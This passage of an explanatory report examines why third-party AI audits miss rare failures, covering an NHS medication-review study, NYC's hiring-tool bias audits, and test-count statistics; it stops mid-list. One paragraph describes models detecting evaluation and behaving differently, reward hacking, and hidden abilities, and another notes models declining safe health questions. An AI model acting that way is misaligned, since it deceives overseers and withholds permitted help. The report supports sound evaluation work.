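# Third-party audits of AI systems: why they miss rare and hidden failures, and what expert-led evaluation would need

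## What an AI audit is, and how checklists, automated tests and expert review differ

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against criteria set in advance. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own public claims. Auditors have examined software that ranks job applicants, systems that read X-rays, face recognition used by police, and the large language models behind general-purpose chatbots. Some auditors work under contract to the company they examine, some work for a regulator, and some are journalists or academics acting on their own initiative.

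The term "audit" comes from finance, where an outside accountant checks a company's books. AI has no settled equivalent of accounting rules, so an AI audit can be anything from an afternoon of spreadsheet calculations to weeks of specialists reading an unreleased model's reasoning. Two systems may both have passed an audit even though they were checked for different things.

"Evaluation" is a narrower term than "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. One audit may contain dozens of evaluations alongside interviews and document checks. Red-teaming is an evaluation in which testers try to provoke failures,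 as an attacker or a very persistent user might.

It also matters who examines the system. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own system. In a second-party assessment, someone with a business interest does, typically a customer checking a supplier. In a third-party audit, an outside body does. Usage varies. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an auditor "external" if the audited firm hired it, and keep "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the firm did not hire. The looser sense, which covers both, is common in AI policy. Developers know their own systems best, and *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), found internal evaluation more mature than independent evaluation. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough,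 partly because companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders.

### One chatbot, examined three ways

A chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines might consist of a language model, a database of drug leaflets that the model uses, a filter that blocks dangerous replies, and the app that patients see.

A checklist audit checks only a fixed list of items. The questions that NTIA recommends for audits could supply such a list. They include whether the company keeps adequate documentation, has somebody review the system's operation periodically, tells users that they are talking to an AI, and contributes to a database of adverse incidents. An auditor can settle most of this from paperwork, at low cost, and a second auditor would probably reach the same answers. ForHumanity, one of the organisations that commented to the agency, wanted audits kept as close as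 possible to yes-or-no questions, since auditors might be liable for false assurance. Checklists can also find important problems, such as a missing incident log, without which a company will be slow to learn that its chatbot is hurting people. But a company could pass every item while its chatbot tells a patient to take methotrexate every day. Patients take this arthritis drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill. NTIA's list also includes whether the system is fit for purpose in its actual setting. Documents cannot settle that, so an auditor has to go beyond the checklist to answer it properly.

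Automated testing examines the chatbot's answers. The auditor runs a prepared set of questions through the chatbot, and a program or a second language model scores the replies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI bodies, recommends the method in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for its scale and consistency, since an auditor can ask thousands of questions and repeat them after every update. The guidance also warns that automating leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score. For example, it is easy to mark an answer about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol right or wrong, but harder to mark whether a reply suited a frail 80-year-old with five other prescriptions.

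Expert review brings in people who know the field, in this case pharmacists or doctors, who choose what to probe and interpret what they see. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) shows what this can add. It tested a system, similar to the imaginary chatbot, that read patients' records and flagged prescribing problems for clinicians. A clinician experienced in medication safety checked the system's output for 277 real patients from the north-west of England. When judged on whether a patient had any problem at all, the system caught all 206 patients who did, and its overall accuracy was 95.7%. An automated test scored on that question would have produced only those results. The clinician also judged whether the system had named the right problems and proposed the right remedy, and found its output fully correct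 for 130 patients, or 46.9%. The researchers deliberately included many complicated patients, so 46.9% is not an estimate for the general population, but both percentages come from the same 277 people.

Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors about pharmacology. In one case, a woman was taking ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because her doctor intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet contains. The system advised stopping the smaller tablet as a duplicate. In another, the system recommended restarting all four heart medicines that an 80-year-old woman with heart failure and documented frailty had come off nine months earlier. Someone writing test questions from a drug reference book would be unlikely to think of either case.

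Experts miss things too. One clinician needed about two months to review those 277 patients and saw the system's answers while judging them, which encourages agreement. To estimate this effect, Normand and colleagues ran the system ten times on each patient and calculated that it would agree with its own first verdict 87.8% of the time. They treated the gap between that figure and 95.7% as the minimum effect of anchoring. That inference is too strong, because a system that is right 90% of the time on every patient agrees with itself only 82% of the time, so accuracy can exceed self-agreement without any anchoring. The automated reruns are more useful for revealing instability, which a reviewer who reads one answer per patient can't see. Patients whom the system had at first left unflagged stayed unflagged in only 62.9% of repeat runs.

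For these reasons, auditors often combine the methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes a layered approach in which automated scores serve as a baseline or screen, people check the automatic grader against their own judgement on a representative sample, and evaluators read transcripts, especially those of odd or failed runs. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, a study of what chatbots tell patients about sedation, combined expert scoring with a checklist of safety-critical points and found that the chatbots often omitted such points. A checklist written by people who know which omissions are dangerous is much more useful than a list of required documents.

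### Edge cases, tail risks and hidden failures

An edge case is an unusual input or situation that ordinary test data rarely contain. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, a review of the field, reports that language models trained on medical texts did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training data ended. If an auditor's question set follows the same textbooks as the training data, it will also contain few of these cases.

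Tail risk is the risk of outcomes that are unlikely in any one use but severe when they occur. In the English study, a clinician judged that most of the system's failures would have caused no harm or mild harm if someone had acted on them. One failure was potentially severe. The system advised stopping verapamil immediately and did not account for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate. An audit of a few dozen patients could easily have missed this error, which a chatbot with a million users would repeat.

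A hidden failure is a fault that the headline score does not show, sometimes because the score is an average. *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy* tested a model that has long been superseded. The answers had median scores of 5 for both accuracy and safety, yet 9% had critical omissions, such as a missing warning about a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A median depends only on the middle of the ranking, so far more than 9% of the answers could have been dangerous without changing it.

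Other failures stay hidden because nobody tests for them. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) point out that independent audits of medical models have concentrated on unsafe answers and neglected safe questions that a model declines. They studied Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with a safeguard that passes requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to another model. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but nobody knew whether that figure held for health questions, which contain many biological and chemical words.

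The system's own behaviour may also hide a fault. Some models detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Some get a high score through reward hacking, which means using a shortcut that the test's designers did not intend, such as looking up the answers online. A model may also have abilities that it does not display under default settings, so evaluators try to draw out its strongest abilities or worst behaviour, a process called elicitation. If the elicitation is weak, evaluators can learn little about the model from a low score.

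### What the auditor can see

What an auditor can find depends heavily on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms that most later work uses. In the table, weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and activations are the values it computes while handling a particular input.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could mean for the medicines chatbot |
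|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Asking questions as a patient would and reading the replies |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as written reasoning or the probabilities of possible next words | Seeing that the model noted a patient's kidney disease and then left it out of the reply |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Computing which wordings break the safeguards, or retraining to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns |
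| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, logs and internal test results | Learning that nobody has updated the leaflet database for two years |

Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in both. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor may have all the company's paperwork but no access to the model. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing cannot examine the parts of a system one by one. If the chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a black-box auditor cannot tell whether the model declined it or the filter blocked it, or what would happen if the filter failed. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. It exposes no trade secrets, and a bad reply clearly comes from the system, whereas a suspicious pattern in the training data may never lead to one. The two positions are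 compatible. Researchers have since tested how much the extra access helps by planting flaws in models for auditors to find.

Besides access to the model, *Frontier AI Auditing* lists dozens of things an auditor may need, including incident reports, board minutes, user complaints, interviews with staff, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Logs of real use deserve particular attention. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analysed 1,192 exchanges between patients and a chatbot before medical visits. Patients mentioned medication in 11.4% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned it in 58.9% of its replies, usually to urge caution. So at least four in five of the replies about medication answered a message that had not mentioned any. An auditor who tested the imaginary chatbot only with questions about medicines would miss the advice it gives about them to patients who haven't brought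 them up.

Time and computing power also limit audits. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside evaluators who test a frontier model before release have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. Running each question many times at the model's highest reasoning setting may cost more than small auditors can afford, and the international guidance doesn't say whether a cheaper version of an evaluation still counts as good practice.

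### Who does the auditing

As of late 2026, a few kinds of organisation audit AI systems. Consultancies and specialist firms sell audits to companies that use AI in fields such as hiring, where New York City law requires them. A few research groups test frontier models: METR, a nonprofit that measures how much models can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their developers; and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that hosted the launch of a network of independent evaluators. Government institutes, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

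Research on AI audits is less mature than the word "audit" suggests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) reviews the literature on system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. For the chatbot, that would mean the path from leaflet database to model to filter to patient. Of 4,259 documents, 58 qualified for the review. Roughly two-thirds of those described a concept or proposal rather than applying an existing method (65.5% in the paper's results, "over 66%" in its discussion). Over half named no explicit auditor role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of these "audits" are closer to evaluations. Their searches ended in November 2024 and drew mainly on academic databases, so the review misses recent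 testing of frontier models and much commercial work. Still, a third of the documents dealt with health care, where one would expect auditing to be most advanced.

A clean audit report is therefore hard to interpret. It may mean that the system has no serious fault, or that the auditor's method, access or time could not reveal one. Its value depends on how likely the audit was to find a fault if one existed. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the false-negative rate is the share of real faults that the test misses. Suppose that one in ten medicines chatbots has a certain dangerous flaw, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would catch the flaw 95% of the time, a clean report cuts the chance that a chatbot has it from 10% to about half a percent. If the audit would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to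 about 8%.

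## New York City's hiring-tool law: an audit that follows a checklist

New York City forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the requirement since 5 July 2023. The auditor mainly performs one prescribed calculation. Employers must publish the results, so outsiders have been able to examine what the calculation reveals.

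The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and that serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Programs that rank CVs or score recorded interviews could qualify. According to a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must engage an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the latest audit on their website. They must also tell candidates that they will use the tool, what it assesses, and that candidates can ask for a different selection process or an accommodation. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

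### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, the number of people the tool selected divided by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and the men's is 1. If a tool scores applicants and leaves the employer to decide who advances, the auditor counts everyone who scored above the median of the whole sample as selected. The auditor does this for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women.

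A ratio of 0.75 falls below the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally regard any ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the New York law sets no pass mark and requires no action whatever the result. An employer whose tool scores 0.75, or even 0.25, can publish the figure and keep using the tool. The employer might still be breaking the city's anti-discrimination law, which a different body, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces.

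The ratio also doesn't show whether a gap could be due to chance. If a tool treated men and women exactly alike, samples of 100 each would produce a gap at least as wide as 40 to 30 about one time in seven. With 1,000 of each, the same ratio of 0.75 would almost certainly reflect a real difference.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, never by sex alone. The results look better in an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, where 96% of the 386 ratios collected were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because those ratios came from only 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so many reports will contain a low ratio even if low ratios are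 rare.

The law sets no pass mark, but some employers, vendors and auditors have described these results as though it did. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" in reports that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of that audit did not state how many applicants were in each group.

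### What the calculation leaves out

The first fault is the law's narrow criteria, which cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability or pregnancy, all long-standing grounds of discrimination in hiring. According to Gerchick and colleagues, Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying contributed to the narrow scope.

Suppose a tool for scoring recorded interviews marks down applicants who stammer, and 1% of applicants do. The tool could reject every one of them, doing them serious harm, and the failure would hardly show in the published figures. Even if they were all men, the men's impact ratio would fall only from 1 to 0.98.

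The law's rules also let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In practice this has often meant Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. It can be reasonable to exclude very small groups, because if only ten people in a group applied, one more selection raises its rate by ten percentage points. But the rule sets a share of the data, not a number of people. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, analysed a recruitment company's records of 77,460 candidates. In that data set, an auditor could omit a group of 1,549 people, which is plenty for a reliable selection rate.

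The calculation also doesn't test whether the tool can pick good employees. It uses only the tool's outputs and each applicant's group, and doesn't include how well the people who were hired performed. A tool that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1. A low ratio could mean that the tool is biased, or that a smaller share of one group held a licence the job requires. The auditor would need to know much more about the job and the applicants to tell which.

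#### Whose data the auditor uses

The rules let auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit may not show how the tool treated its own applicants. Pooling can also hide discrimination. For example, one employer's settings might lead the tool to advance 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so that the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.60. A larger employer advances 150 of 300 men and 150 of 300 women. Together they advance 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, which gives a pooled ratio of 0.90 that both employers could post.

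Pooling different jobs can have the same effect. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reported on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

Readers of a published audit usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that reports from different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had many identical results for tools made by the vendor HireVue. They thought the reports probably drew on the same analyses. That may be legal, but it makes the reports much less informative about each company.

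An auditor may use test data if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some, a random number function in Python generated the applicants' scores. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. It is hard to see how such results could be related to the tool's effect on real applicants.

Missing data are a problem even when the records are real. Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these unknown applicants could shift each ratio if they all belonged to one group. Counting them all as rejected gives the group's lowest possible selection rate, and counting them all as selected gives its highest. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 women advanced. If another 50 applicants did not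 state their sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 30/150 to 80/150. If the men's rate stays at 0.40, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.33.

On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages suggest that a published ratio of, say, 0.85 is less certain than its two decimal places imply, though neither shows that the tools discriminated.

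#### What a cut at the median hides

For tools that score applicants, the city's first draft of the rules compared the groups' average scores. The final version compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This calculation assumes that employers advance exactly half of their applicants, which they seldom do. Filippi and colleagues consider the final version an improvement but still unreliable.

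In one of their theoretical examples, two groups have the same average score of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 6 in one group and 14 in the other. Half of each group scores above the median, so both impact ratios are 1. But if the employer interviews only applicants who score above 60, it will interview about 24% of the group with the wider spread and about 5% of the other, which gives an impact ratio of 0.20. If the employer instead rejects only the lowest scorers, the bias is against the group with the wider spread.

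Filippi and colleagues then looked at the recruitment company's real data. The company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as the cut-off. Analysing each model's results by sex and by ethnicity gave 20 sets of results. In four of these, using the median instead of the actual cut-off changed whether some group's ratio was below 0.8. The median missed a low ratio in three cases and gave a false alarm in the fourth. The table shows the results by ethnicity for one of the models.

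| Group | Impact ratio at the median | Impact ratio at the company's cut-off | Share of possible cut-offs with a ratio of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99% |
| White | 0.87 | 0.85 | 83% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.85 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Two or more ethnicities | 0.85 | 0.75 | 65% |
| Black | 0.72 | 0.70 | 33% |

The legally required figure would have shown the problem for Black candidates but not the one for candidates of two or more ethnicities. Filippi and colleagues propose two alternative measures, the one in the last column and the average impact ratio across all possible cut-offs. Either can give more weight to the cut-offs an employer is likely to use.

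The real data show a smaller problem than the theoretical examples. One of the three misses came down to the difference between 0.800 and 0.786, and most of the 20 comparisons gave the same result either way. But this company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale. An employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants makes its decisions far from the median, and it could learn very little about them from the audit. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, a firm that sells audits under this law, so they were criticising a measure that their own firm would have to compute, although more elaborate calculations might also bring it more business.

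### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

The second fault is that some tools that affect hiring decisions never have to be audited. The city's rules say that a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion is outside the law, even if the score decides thousands of close cases. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to publish its reasoning.

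Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look up 391 employers as a job applicant would. Only 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the notice to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two percentages does not measure law-breaking.

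When a company publishes no audit report, outsiders can't tell whether it has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The missing reports also make the published results hard to generalise from, because the audits that do appear are unlikely to be a random sample. A company that privately finds an impact ratio of 0.5 has an incentive to decide that its tool is exempt, since publishing the figure could invite a discrimination claim. How often this happens is unknown.

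Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues also complained that the law is vague, and feared that bad actors would exploit this to cherry-pick results or comply only on paper. They said they struggled to get the data they needed. Auditors have little reason to insist on that data, because the firms they audit choose and pay them.

### Weak enforcement

A regulator could have made up for some of these faults by questioning companies closely. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that judged the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Two firms that advise employers, DLA Piper and DCI Consulting Group, have described the findings in some detail. DCI sells bias audits under the law and carried out about a fifth of those in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Both firms could expect more work from stricter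 enforcement, but they agree on the main figures.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential instances. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The 17 are potential violations, not companies, and nobody has fully investigated them. Still, the difference is too large to be explained by minor disagreements over interpretation. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

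The choice of companies was a more basic problem. The 32 came from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department therefore could not have found an employer that should have posted an audit and hadn't, which is presumably the more serious offence.

For those cases the department relied on complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 information line, and 75% of them never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even if every call got through, an applicant who receives a standard rejection email would have little reason to suspect a faulty algorithm, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying. The department nevertheless told the Comptroller that it saw no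 evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources forced it to wait for complaints.

Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, the department accepted ten in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it agreed to consult the technology office, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools when it investigates. Annual renewal needs checking, since Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. But the department refused to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about.

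The department's attitude may have changed since. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In his first ten months the department gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and he made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders research on how such tools affect employees. The department's proposed rules, though, deal with hidden fees and customer-service chatbots rather than bias audits. More vigorous enforcement would probably produce more audits and fewer incomplete ones, but the audits would still contain the same calculation.

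### The case for a checklist

Despite the audit's faults, the city may have had good reasons not to ask experts to examine each tool thoroughly. A thorough examination takes weeks of a specialist's time, and the law applies to any employer in the city that uses a covered tool. The impact ratio requires only a table of applicants, their groups and their results. An auditor can compute it without seeing the software, so vendors don't have to reveal trade secrets.

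A fixed calculation also spares auditors from deciding what fairness means. Without one, each auditor would choose its own criteria, because there are no settled norms, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also notes, and employers could shop around for the most flattering. Liability matters too, as ForHumanity argued to the NTIA. An auditor can safely sign a statement that the women's impact ratio in a certain data set was 0.75, since anyone with the data can check it, but certifying that a tool was fair would be a promise about applicants and circumstances that no one had examined, and the auditor might have to defend it in court.

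Comparability is the strongest argument for the checklist, and the critics' own work supports it. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits by 11 auditors, and work out the effect of missing data, only because the law required everyone to report the same few statistics. The Comptroller's staff could reread the 32 companies' audits and find faults for the same reason. Neither review would have been possible on that scale if each company had published a specialist's essay about its software instead.

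The audits were less comparable than the law intended. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. The auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark. Suppose the selection rate is 0.40 for White applicants, 0.30 for Black applicants and 0.50 for a group of only ten people. With the small group as the benchmark, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.60. An auditor who thinks ten people are too few will use White applicants as the benchmark instead, and report 0.75 for Black applicants and 1.25 for the small group. Some reports also had selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants printed beside them. And 86% of the audits did not give the date of the tool's first use, which the law requires and which takes no expertise to supply. Even a checklist audit needs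 clear definitions and people to check that auditors follow them.

New York could fix much of this without abandoning the checklist. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, a standard format, more protected groups, results for a range of cut-offs, and error bounds for missing data. Filippi and colleagues' measures could be added to the same spreadsheet. These changes would catch the pooled ratios and misleading medians at little extra cost, and New York should adopt most of them. They would not catch the interview tool that marks down people who stammer, because few employers record who stammers. To find that fault, someone would need to know enough about speech and recruitment to suspect it, and be able to run recordings of applicants who stammer through the tool.

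## How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

An auditor who isn't looking for a particular fault may still find one by running many tests. The rarer the fault, the more tests this takes, and for rare faults the number soon exceeds what most audits can run.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, and an auditor tests it on n inputs drawn at random from those uses. The system has a 1 − p chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next, its chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

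If the medicines chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one question in 100,000, an auditor who asks 1,000 random questions has only about a 1% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs to ask about 300,000. If the chatbot became as popular as the big general-purpose ones and answered 100 million questions a day, about 1,000 of those replies would be dangerous.

The same formula shows how little a clean result proves. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with n failure-free tests is the rate at which all n would pass only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. At 100 million uses a day, that could still mean up to 300,000 failures a day.

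Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). If we count questions instead of hours, a chatbot that has answered 1,000 questions safely has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of answering all of the next 100 million safely.

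### What it is worth to know where to look

Now suppose the chatbot's dangerous replies all concern methotrexate, the once-a-week arthritis drug. One question in 1,000 is about this drug, and the chatbot gets 1% of those questions dangerously wrong. The overall failure rate is still 1 in 100,000. But a pharmacist who suspects methotrexate can ask only about that drug, and about 300 questions will give her a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

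| Number of tests | Chance that random tests find the fault | Chance that methotrexate tests find it | Upper limit on the overall rate if random tests find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | over 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 0.003% |
| 300,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | 0.001% |

Because the pharmacist suspects methotrexate, she needs only a thousandth as many questions. Only about 300 of the 300,000 random questions would be about methotrexate, and the rest could not reveal the fault. Even if she suspected ten drugs and asked 300 questions about each, she would need 3,000 questions, a hundredth of the random total. An expert's list can omit the drug that matters, but outside specialists have found groups of patients on whom hospital AI systems fail.

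If three of the 300 replies are dangerous, the pharmacist knows that the chatbot fails on about 1% of methotrexate questions, but not how often it fails overall. To estimate the overall rate, she has to multiply that 1% by the share of real questions that concern methotrexate. If that share is 0.1%, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. She would probably need the company's usage logs to know the share, and if her estimate of it is ten times too high, her overall rate will be too. Her figure also leaves out any failures that involve other drugs.

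If an auditor guesses wrong about where a failure lies, tests aimed at that guess will miss it. Three hundred faultless replies about warfarin would suggest that the system handles warfarin well, but they wouldn't reveal a fault in its answers about methotrexate. So it makes sense for an auditor to spend some of the budget on random questions, which are inefficient but don't depend on a theory of what might go wrong.

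### Driverless cars and aircraft software

Testing driverless cars raises the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far the cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In the United States, crashes kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

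The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. For the chatbot, the same precision would require nearly 10 million random questions.

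Road tests can still measure more common harms. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could show whether the injury rate is acceptable. A larger fleet would also shorten the test. Ten thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but putting that many cars on the road would already be much of the deployment the test was meant to justify. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods besides test-driving, and that regulators need rules that can adapt as evidence comes in.

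Even a well-measured average can mislead. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Phil Koopman (2025) argued that safety depends on where risk is concentrated as well as on the net failure rate. For example, a fleet might kill fewer people overall while shifting risk onto some group of road users. The chatbot's headline score has the same weakness.

Aircraft software has to meet a stricter standard. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a critical system has about a 10% chance of causing one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft usually has many critical systems.

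Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software against a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this standard would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the program, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

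They also considered a possible shortcut, which is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers repeatedly test a program and fix the bugs they find, then extend the curve. In one experiment, the rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The early bugs are easy to find because they cause frequent failures, but the remaining ones cause failures less and less often. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

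Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a company's good record of building safe software with a long clean test helps only modestly. From the record alone, if ten earlier products had all met the standard and there were no other reason to trust the company's methods, their formula would put the chance that the next one meets it at 11/12. That is far below the confidence that aircraft software needs, and it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

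Language models can be tested faster than aircraft because an auditor can run thousands of copies at once. Automated testing can therefore detect a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. But Butler and Finelli warned that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. At the pace of the clinician in Normand and colleagues' study, checking 300,000 answers would take about 180 years, and checking the pharmacist's 300 would take a little over two months. Auditors can use another model to score the answers, but they will then find only the failures that model detects.

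### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from each test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a safe reply 999 times and a dangerous one the next time. The paper calls the probability that a question produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. An auditor who asks each question once may see only safe replies, but measuring elicitation probabilities also shows which questions are most likely to produce that behaviour. The auditor can use the probabilities for those questions to forecast what will happen with many more questions.

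The method has four steps:

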